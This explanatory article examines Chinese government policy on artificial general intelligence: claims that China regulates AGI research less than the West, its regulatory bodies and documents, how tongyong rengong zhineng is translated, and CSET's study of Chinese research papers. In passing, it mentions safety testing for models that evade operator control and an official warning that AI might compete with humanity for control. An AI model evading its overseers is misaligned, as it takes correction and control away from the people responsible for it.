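# Chinese government policy on artificial general intelligence, and whether it limits AGI research less than Western practice does

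## What does it mean to say that China limits AGI research less?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Several leading laboratories in the United States and China say it is their goal. American politicians and executives often say that China limits its laboratories' pursuit of AGI less than Western countries do, and they usually conclude that new American rules would give China the lead. Some specialists in Chinese policy say nearly the opposite, that China regulates AI more heavily than any other country. Both groups can point to real facts, because often one is talking about building powerful models and the other about offering them to the public.

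The argument predates the current chatbots. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* places his testimony near the start of a long history of lobbying.

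### Who makes the claim

The commentator Scott Jennings put the claim most bluntly on 16 September 2026, when he warned against "handicapping American innovation while China speeds ahead with zero regulation", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). Three days earlier, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development, arguing that China would overtake the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

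OpenAI (2025) made the argument directly to the American government in a submission of 13 March 2025. It described an American industry approaching AGI and a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states pass their own AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American firms than against Chinese ones. OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright and asked for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models.

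Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China "is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that he contrasted the prospect of "50 new regulations" in American states with Chinese energy subsidies, and that he softened his prediction later that day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025) also reports, in paraphrase, that he cited fewer regulatory hurdles in China.

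Even people who want limits share part of the premise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Amodei warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks that China's strategically lenient approach to regulation may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

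These claims differ. Jennings says that China has no rules, which is false. Johnson and Amodei say that Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did, which is the claim most directly relevant to AGI research. OpenAI, discussing state laws, says that American law has limited reach over Chinese firms. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what Chinese law requires of those firms. Zhang's point is about how officials apply existing rules. People often make a further statement alongside these claims. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That recommendation is based on the idea that there is a race, but whether the Chinese state is racing is a separate question from how strictly it controls its laboratories.

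Several of the speakers also have something to gain. Huang sells chips, and Washington bars him from selling the best ones to China. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". These interests are a good reason to check the claim against Chinese rules and practice, though they don't make it wrong.

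### The opposite claim

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for the opposing view in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He was responding to President Trump, who had called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger America's lead. Sheehan argues that for four years China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations", with more than half a dozen binding national rules, and that Chinese companies largely caught up during that time.

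His main example is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. Developers must register a model with the government and test it extensively before releasing it to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval. Baidu, for example, showed a first version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until months later, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Other companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By comparison, the order that Trump eventually signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary programme of government testing thirty days before release.

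China regulates the public release of chatbots more heavily than the American federal government does, so the "zero regulation" version of the claim is false. But the delays Sheehan describes affected deployment, and his evidence does not show that any official held up the training of a more capable model.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, repeats that China has the most detailed AI regulations in the world, but adds that technical research on frontier AI safety has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China. He means tests of whether a model can discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. A country can therefore have the most detailed rules and still have less practice in looking for the dangers that people associate with AGI.

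Chan (2026) makes much the same distinction in *China is scared of AI*. He writes that Chinese regulation is mostly about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and psychological dependence on chatbots. Most new public-facing models must be registered and pass tests. Meanwhile, Chinese companies, like American ones, are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. A laboratory can do much of that work before the public uses the model.

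Accounts of enforcement also differ. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* ranks Chinese AI rules among the toughest in the world but calls their enforcement lax. Sheehan says regulators learned how the technology works through years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". The critical account and the sympathetic one may be describing the same change.

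### Kinds of limit

A limit is anything that can stop work on a model, delay it or attach conditions to it. Limits come from different sources, and much of the confusion arises because people count one kind for China and another for the West.

Binding law, such as China's generative AI regulation, the European Union's AI Act and American state laws, carries penalties. Official guidance, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework, sets out what a government wants without punishing those who ignore it. The framework's 2025 version warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes and can usually rewrite. One example is a frontier safety policy, in which a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

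Even without a rule, a shortage can hold research back more than a statute does. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint on Chinese computing power. Chinese developers also depend on learning from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The chip shortage is not evidence that Beijing is restraining research, since American export controls cause much of it and the Chinese government is trying to end it.

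### One model, five stages

Definitions of AGI vary enough to affect the comparison. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, say AGI is commonly defined as the point at which AI matches or outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. ChinaTalk sets a higher bar, defining AGI as systems that surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, whose bar sounds lower. He says AGI will perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI.

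Nobody regulates "AGI research" under that name with any precision, so this section looks at frontier models, from which AGI might come. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A laboratory building one in Beijing or San Francisco would go through five stages, and a limit can apply at any of them.

1. Training. The laboratory gathers data and computing power and produces the model. A limit here might be a cap on computing power, a licence, a rule on training data or a promise to pause.
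2. Testing. Staff or outsiders examine what the model can do. They may look for forbidden political answers, for help with biological weapons, or for attempts to escape control.
3. Internal use. Before any release, the laboratory's own researchers set the model to writing code and running experiments for its successor. Recursive self-improvement would happen at this stage.
4. Publication of weights. The laboratory publishes the model's parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. It cannot take them back afterwards.
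5. Public service. The laboratory opens a chatbot to ordinary users.

Training, testing and internal use matter most to the claim about AGI research. Sheehan's strongest evidence concerns chatbots, and the testing it describes is required to launch one. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify because it both releases a product and gives every other laboratory material for research.

### Who makes Chinese AI policy

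Communist Party leaders set the direction of AI policy. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found little sign that Xi Jinping had managed the details of AI rules by then. Xi named broad priorities, such as AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and left officials to work out the rest. The Chinese term for the first of these, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security, including political security.

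Below the leadership, the State Council issues national plans and can propose laws to the National People's Congress, the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has done most of the regulating. It drafts the rules, often with experts from other ministries' research institutes, and then brings in those ministries to co-sign them. Its original job is controlling online content, which partly explains why the early rules concentrate on models' output. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research and research ethics, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes AI safety standards and frameworks under the CAC's guidance. City and provincial governments mostly offer help. ChinaTalk notes that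 Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives that pool data and computing power.

The documents that these bodies produce differ greatly in weight.

| Document | Issuer | Example | Force on a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout | Party leadership | Spring 2023 meeting that mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* | None in law, but ministries and cities act on it |
| Plan or opinion | State Council, Party Central Committee | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | Steers officials, money and later rules |
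| Law | National People's Congress | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Binding, with the highest legal rank |
| Departmental rule | CAC, usually with ministries | Generative AI regulation (2023) | Binding |
| Technical standard | TC260 and similar committees | Standards that fill in the details of a rule | Often voluntary in form, but can decide how a company meets a binding rule |
| Guidance | TC260, expert committees | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty of its own |
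| Local plan | Cities and provinces | AGI initiative in Beijing | Mostly subsidies and computing power |

A policy statement can be politically important without being legally binding. A sentence in a Politburo readout can move more money than a statute, but a laboratory cannot break it as it could a CAC rule. Similarly, a warning about loss of control in a guidance document shows what officials are thinking about but does not oblige anyone to stop a training run. China also has no comprehensive AI law and has preferred a series of narrow regulations, an approach Sheehan links to the official catchphrase "small, fast, flexible".

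### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim would be right if the San Francisco laboratory had to stop, wait or meet conditions while training, testing or internally using its model, and the Beijing laboratory could do the same work without any comparable check. The best evidence would be a Western company that saw a warning sign and halted work because of a law or its own policy, and a Chinese company that saw the same sign and carried on.

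Two kinds of finding would count against the claim that China limits AGI research less than the West does. The first is a Chinese rule or official order that applies to training or internal use because of what a model can do, with some sign that officials enforce it. The second is evidence that Western companies drop their commitments when a competitor gets close, which would mean that Chinese and Western laboratories are about equally free, whatever their published policies. Neither a large number of Chinese chatbot rules nor a shortage of chips would settle the question.

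Chinese officials can presumably stop a training run without a regulation on training runs. Foreign analysts sometimes dismiss Chinese regulations because the Party can disregard them, an argument that Sheehan reports but thinks overdone. The same power lets the Party act without a written rule. Xi, for example, decided to cancel the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government. The record of what officials have stopped therefore matters as much as the text of the rules.

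## What do official Chinese documents say about AGI?

Chinese officials have published a great deal about AI since 2017 but very little about AGI. The phrase that can mean AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), appears in the State Council's 2017 plan, in one sentence of a 2023 Politburo readout, in several city and provincial plans, and in half a sentence of the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026. In all of these passages, officials encourage work on the technology and set no limit, deadline or national budget. Specialists disagree about whether the phrase means human-level AI.

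### One phrase, two translations

*Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and officials often use it in mundane ways. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told industrial bodies to plan for *tongyong* large models alongside industry-specific ones, according to Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. *Tongyong* plainly means "general-purpose" there. The full phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can therefore mean AGI, or just AI that handles many different tasks, like a chatbot but unlike a face-recognition system. "General AI" is a fair neutral translation.

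Four documents matter most for the dispute. Johnson quotes the Chinese wording of the first and third. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes the second, and an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the fourth.

| Document | Chinese wording | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, State Council, 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI |
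| Readout of a Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险 | Attach importance to developing general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation, attach importance to preventing risks |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths for general AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general AI |

Much of the English-language debate draws on work from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University whose analysts have taken more than one position. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) accepted that "artificial general intelligence" is a recognised translation of the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能, but rejected it because English speakers tie AGI to human intelligence. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the phrase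 refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They also noted that Chinese writers put "general" before "artificial intelligence" and seldom use the order that corresponds to "artificial general intelligence" (人工通用智能).

CSET's translators took the same view in January 2025, when they translated Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), a Chinese news article. They used "general purpose AI" and explained in a note that by the Chinese term, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition.

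William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who led the 2022 work, later played down the distinction. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They traced the Chinese term to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, was calling AGI, and said that "both sides are talking the same endgame." CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* likewise defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills, a comparison with humans that the 2022 report had rejected.

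Some Chinese writing with official standing uses the Chinese phrase for AGI to mean human-level AI. In January 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. In the English translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the newspaper's editor describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu write the Chinese phrase once and then switch to the English abbreviation "AGI", which leaves little doubt that they mean human-level AI. But the editor's afterword describes AI as moving from specialised to general-purpose, so both senses appear on the same page.

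The origin of the phrase and the habit of adding "AGI" in brackets show that it can mean AGI, but to tell what the drafters of a particular plan meant, one has to read the sentence in context.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan is dated 8 July 2017. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) classes it as government policy, applicable nationwide and still valid. The plan's goals and output targets concern AI as a whole. China is to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. According to the ChinAI Archive, the State Council wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan of output by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030.

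CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* opens by claiming that China used this plan to announce that it intends to create broadly capable AI, "also called 'artificial general intelligence'". It adds that the plan describes general AI as a key to dominating the field and gaining a "first-mover advantage", and research modelled on the brain as a path towards general AI. Hannas and Chang had already centred their account of Chinese AI on that advantage in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project* (2021).

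How far CSET and its critics disagree about what the State Council wanted depends on the words "also called". If AGI is only another name for broadly capable AI, they nearly agree. A reader who takes AGI to mean a machine as able as a person will infer a much stronger claim, which CSET's own 2022 definition does not support. Hannas and colleagues reasoned that an early lead in AI would keep widening because AI is expected to produce better versions of itself. That is their explanation of why the first-mover advantage would matter so much, and they do not quote the State Council as giving it.

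CSET also looked for evidence that Chinese scientists were acting on the plan. Its analysts gathered 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on subjects they judged to be precursors of AGI, such as reasoning, memory, robotics and brain-inspired chips. They deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications, and 61 of the 850 discussed AGI without addressing a specific technical problem. The collection shows that many Chinese researchers work on hard problems in AI, but it can't settle what the State Council meant by *tongyong*, since a scientist would study reasoning and memory under either translation.

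The wording favours the critics. "Data-driven mathematical models and theory" is a subject for scientists to study. It could be the theory behind systems that learn many tasks from data, or early groundwork for human-level machines, but either way the State Council did not tell anyone to build such a machine. Johnson also quotes the phrase "strong generalization capabilities" as evidence that AGI was a research target. In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases not in its training data, and engineers want it in ordinary products too.

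Other specialists give the phrase little weight. Heide found that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. One participant in the *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* discussion prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and recommends an article whose title denies that the plan included a goal of building AGI. Even Johnson is inconsistent, quoting the phrase from the plan and then writing that Chinese AI policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it by name.

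### The Politburo readout of April 2023

The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, met in late April 2023, and the published summary included one sentence on general AI. Heide says that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted the technology. The sentence uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (重视, "attach importance to"), for both developing general AI and preventing risks, but it gives no specific instructions for either.

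*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, quoted the Politburo sentence and described general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than a chatbot that can do many jobs, since it includes autonomy and creativity, but it doesn't use human ability as the measure. It therefore falls between the two English translations. A newspaper's definition doesn't bind the Politburo, so officials' later actions are the most useful guide to what they understood by the sentence.

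### Beijing's measures and their imitators

Within weeks, Beijing's municipal government published two documents, the "Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence in Beijing" and a plan for an industrial partnership. Beijing was a natural place to start because many of China's leading AI companies and institutes are there. Heide describes both documents as concrete guidelines for government bodies, and they deal mainly with what developers of large models lack.

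City officials put computing power first, describing the need for it as "urgent" (紧迫). They proposed a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud company and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, which would pool and subsidise computing power. Heide infers that teams building large models in the city would get priority. Officials also planned to draw on capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

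For training data, the city set up a "data partnership" with nine founding members, including the Beijing Big Data Centre. It planned one platform for trading data and another for crowdsourced labelling, in which many people mark up examples for a model to learn from. It would also explore opening more government data to developers.

The measures support research on algorithms too, including more efficient training, theories of reasoning and systems that act on their own. According to the Jamestown Foundation, city officials also called for compilers and operating systems suited to large models, platforms for evaluating general AI, and the use of AI in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

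In a short passage on safety, the city wanted independent non-profit bodies to create tests for models, and it encouraged work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people intend. Regulators would have to carry out a security assessment of any model with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力), meaning the ability to influence public opinion on a large scale. This assessment is the only condition on developers in Heide's account of the two documents. It depends on a model's power over opinion, so a system could be very good at research or engineering without triggering it.

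Most of this fits the general-purpose reading, since city officials were writing about existing large models and the shortages that held them back. The clause on "new paths" fits less easily. Johnson translates it as "exploring new paths toward AGI" and reports that these paths involve robots and brain-inspired systems. Officials who wanted only more chatbots would have little reason to fund alternatives to large models, though a city short of chips might also want versatile AI that needs less computing power. The clause therefore shows that officials wanted to go beyond the models of 2023, but it doesn't show how far.

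The views of people around the city government make the stronger reading more plausible. In 2020, Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a specialist in computer vision. In the interview in Yuan, Zhu says that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions according to values. CSET's translators rendered his term as "general purpose AI", but he describes something much closer to AGI. However, Zhu is an adviser and a scientist, and his definition is not the city's.

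Elsewhere the phrase seems to have a more commercial meaning. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025 and co-hosted a national competition for "innovation applications", which drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing, and those that moved to the province could also get subsidies, some worth millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest for more than 120 companies in December 2023. Human-level AI did not exist yet, so companies could not have entered applications of it. In these plans, *tongyong rengong zhineng* must therefore mean something companies could already use.

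Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is more ambitious. It divides the subject into five research fields: embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body), scientific intelligence, spatial intelligence, group intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation article treats the list as a comprehensive programme for AGI, but a Chinese city could support all five fields for the products each might lead to.

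### Two silences in 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, at which Xi Jinping urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). He asked for progress in basic theory, methods and tools, and for Chinese hardware and software that foreigners could not cut off. The session did not mention AGI, according to the introduction to the translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which cites the researcher Kyle Chan.

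Johnson nonetheless argues that Xi tacitly treated AGI as attainable when he called for breakthroughs in "new generation AI", because Party language has included generalisable intelligence within that term since 2017. He reads Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo in the same way, while conceding that Xi didn't use the term AGI then either. By this method, almost any speech in favour of advanced AI would count as support for AGI. The same introduction makes the related criticism that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose reading better.

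Four months later the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), as Document No. 11 of 2025. An "opinion" in this sense is an instruction to lower governments and ministries, and this one was addressed to every province and ministry. According to the Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), more than 70 percent of the relevant users should have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The State Council also wanted large models for science and faster progress on original discoveries.

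AI Plus does not seem to mention AGI. Johnson has the most reason to quote such a mention, but the passages he quotes do not contain the term, and he writes instead of "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This implies that the firm did not find the term in AI Plus, and that it either overlooked the 2017 phrase or does not count it as a mention of AGI.

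The State Council issues opinions to tell provincial governors and ministers what their superiors will judge them on. AI Plus gives them a reason to spread AI agents through factories and hospitals, but it contains no instruction to pursue AGI. This omission suggests that in August 2025 the leadership had not ordered the civilian bureaucracy to build AGI under that name.

The Politburo's public silence on AGI is weak evidence of what the leaders believe, because a readout contains only what officials decided to publish. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that official Chinese statements tend to be more cautious than the American discussion. The silence doesn't rule out military work either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a centrally directed effort to build AGI, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. Rong and Hu's article appeared in *PLA Daily*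 three months before the April study session, so officers at the army's highest academy were already discussing human-level AI while the Politburo left it out of its public language. The silence is equally weak evidence about restrictions, since a private order to stop would not appear in public documents.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The phrase's most prominent appearance so far is in the five-year plan adopted in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the plan as a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030, and the plan's drafters say it identifies the priorities of government work. The phrase appears in Part Four, on digital development. Chapter 12 of the official text, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and the general AI clause is in the section on algorithms.

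The first half of the full sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI, which combines text, images and sound, and in AI agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. The second half is an instruction to explore development paths for general AI. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version by the legal assistance project EUCLERA, translates this as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese clause in the online discussion has no word for "actively" or "towards". *Fazhan lujing* (发展路径) means "development paths", which could be routes to something that does not yet exist or ways of developing something that does. The English therefore presents general AI as a goal more clearly than the Chinese does.

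The surrounding text gives some support to the stronger reading. In the next sentence, the drafters call for developing general-purpose large language models alongside industry-specific ones, and for companies to put them to valuable uses. They treat those models as ready for deployment, so if general AI meant the same thing, there would be little left to explore. The drafters probably had in mind something more capable than the models of early 2026. But they didn't compare it with human ability, and Chinese companies already sell or test the technologies listed in the first half of the sentence that mentions general AI.

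Elsewhere in the plan, a box on frontier science lists the tasks for AI as high-performance chips, basic software, new kinds of model, research on how models reach decisions, and data governance and security. AGI isn't on that list. The box's entry on brain science, however, calls on researchers to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", alongside work on the diagnosis and treatment of brain diseases. That entry is the closest match to CSET's account of a Chinese route to general AI through neuroscience. "Build" is a stronger verb than "explore", but the plan gives no date, funding amount or definition for the system.

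The official documents use their most forceful language for technologies other than AI, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the following section, alongside other strategic frontier technologies such as quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The documents promise only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which a laboratory would need to train much bigger models.

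In the *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* discussion, the first contributor initially thought that giving AGI half a sentence in a 140-page document showed that the drafters didn't understand how important it would be. The same contributor later passed on the argument that a five-year plan matters more than earlier mentions, because superiors usually tie provincial leaders' promotions to it, and expected more concrete policies within months. That argument has some merit, but a superior can't easily grade a provincial leader on "explore", which is much harder to check than numbers for industrial output or adoption.

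### What officials have issued since

The first local plans support this. On 31 July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) set out AI policy for the south-western city until 2030. Chongqing wants its core AI industries to exceed 250 billion yuan and the adoption of smart devices and agents to pass 90 percent. The 90 percent target comes from the State Council's AI Plus. The city also wants breakthroughs in key technologies, but its headline targets measure the industry's size and spread.

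National messages have had the same emphasis. In August 2026, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) traced the official line to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2025, which called for deepening and extending AI Plus and improving AI governance. The government's work report in March 2026 asked for faster adoption of devices and agents and for large-scale commercial use. The newspaper argued that international competition in AI had moved from a contest over technical performance alone to one between whole industries.

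Officials also still use *tongyong* in its everyday sense. In its opinions on AI in manufacturing, issued after AI Plus, the government aims to have three to five "general purpose large models" deeply applied in factories (CSET's translation). No national document since March 2026 appears to have defined general AI or set up a programme, with a responsible ministry, to carry out the call to "explore" it.

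How far these documents reflect the leadership's real aims is a separate question. In April 2026, after the five-year plan had come out, Kyle Chan told a US House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

### Limits, deadlines and budgets

None of these documents, in their known wording, sets a deadline for AGI. Their dated targets are for AI in general and cover world leadership by 2030, output in yuan, and rates of adoption. People sometimes speak of a Chinese deadline for AGI, perhaps because 2030 appears in the 2017 plan and in AI Plus and is the last year of the current five-year plan. Public money does support work called general AI, through Beijing's subsidised computing power and Anhui's grants, but neither amounts to a national AGI budget.

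The documents also contain few restrictions. The Politburo asked for attention to risk, and Beijing's city government wanted security assessments for models that could sway public opinion. Chapter 14 of the five-year plan, in EUCLERA's translation, promises better AI laws, stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security, and a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Such a system could in principle cover training and internal use, but the chapter does not say whether it will. It also doesn't single out general AI or set a level of capability at which a developer would have to stop.

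The national plans encourage the Beijing laboratory at the training stage and promise rules without specifying them. This is only weak evidence that the laboratory can do as it likes, because any binding restrictions would be in the CAC's rules rather than in a plan.

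## Is the Chinese state trying to build AGI?

The Chinese state funds research aimed at AGI and has given one laboratory national status for that work. But as of October 2026, there is no public sign of a national project to build AGI. Chinese officials and state banks have announced large sums for AI, mostly for chips, computing centres and the use of AI in industry. Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a race to build AGI.

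### The two positions

Matthew Johnson makes the boldest claim. In a Jamestown Foundation article of 1 October 2025, he calls the pursuit of AGI a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. He accepts that officials talk a great deal about applications, but argues that applications and research on general models support each other. Widespread use of AI brings the Party economic growth and legitimacy, and breakthroughs give it a technology that foreigners cannot withhold. He says both are part of what the Party calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

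In April 2025, an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The writer judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly wrote in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, also found that officials in Beijing discuss AI mainly in terms of its economic and industrial uses.

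Each side can cite sources close to the leadership. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". But in 2023, a couple of months after the Politburo first mentioned general AI, the same newspaper explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task.

Johnson's reading of spending has the same weakness as his reading of speeches, since almost any support for AI would confirm it. It is more useful to look for things a government would do for AGI but not for ordinary industrial AI, such as gathering the country's best chips in one place or setting a target for what a model must be able to do. ChinaTalk's writer proposed a similar test, saying the verdict could change if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and changed their public tone.

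Johnson also predicted that targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents would become more prescriptive in the short run. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 gave general AI no deadline or budget, which counts somewhat against his prediction.

### What 850 papers can prove

The 850 Chinese papers that CSET collected are evidence of what scientists do. The analysts searched Chinese and English databases for a dozen research topics, then scored the first 500 or so papers to decide which to follow up. A paper earned two points if a specialist judged it significant, and one point each for a leading journal, national-level funding, many citations and many downloads. It needed three points to count as "interesting". The analysts then searched for other work by the same researchers, went through conference proceedings and institutes' websites, and removed anything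 that seemed off topic.

More than 2,000 people at 370 Chinese institutions had written the remaining papers. Peking University appeared on 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation on 152 and Tsinghua University on 139. In 2022 CSET had named 20 organisations that publicly professed an interest in AGI. Of these, 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of 25 papers each, compared with about four for all Chinese institutions. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously". In a one-page summary, CSET went further and said that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

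CSET probably overstates the share of papers from five Beijing institutions. It credits them with 587 of the 850 papers in its collection, or 70 percent, but 587 is the sum of their separate totals, which counts any paper they wrote together more than once. Many papers in the collection have authors at more than one institution, since its 370 institutions average 3.9 papers each, which would come to over 1,400 if none were shared. The five probably share some too, as neighbouring institutes with shared staff usually do.

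The study is better evidence about scientists than about the state. The analysts chose the papers by subject, so the collection can't show what share of Chinese AI research they represent. CSET did not apply the method to another country, and a search of papers from American or British universities might well produce a similar list.

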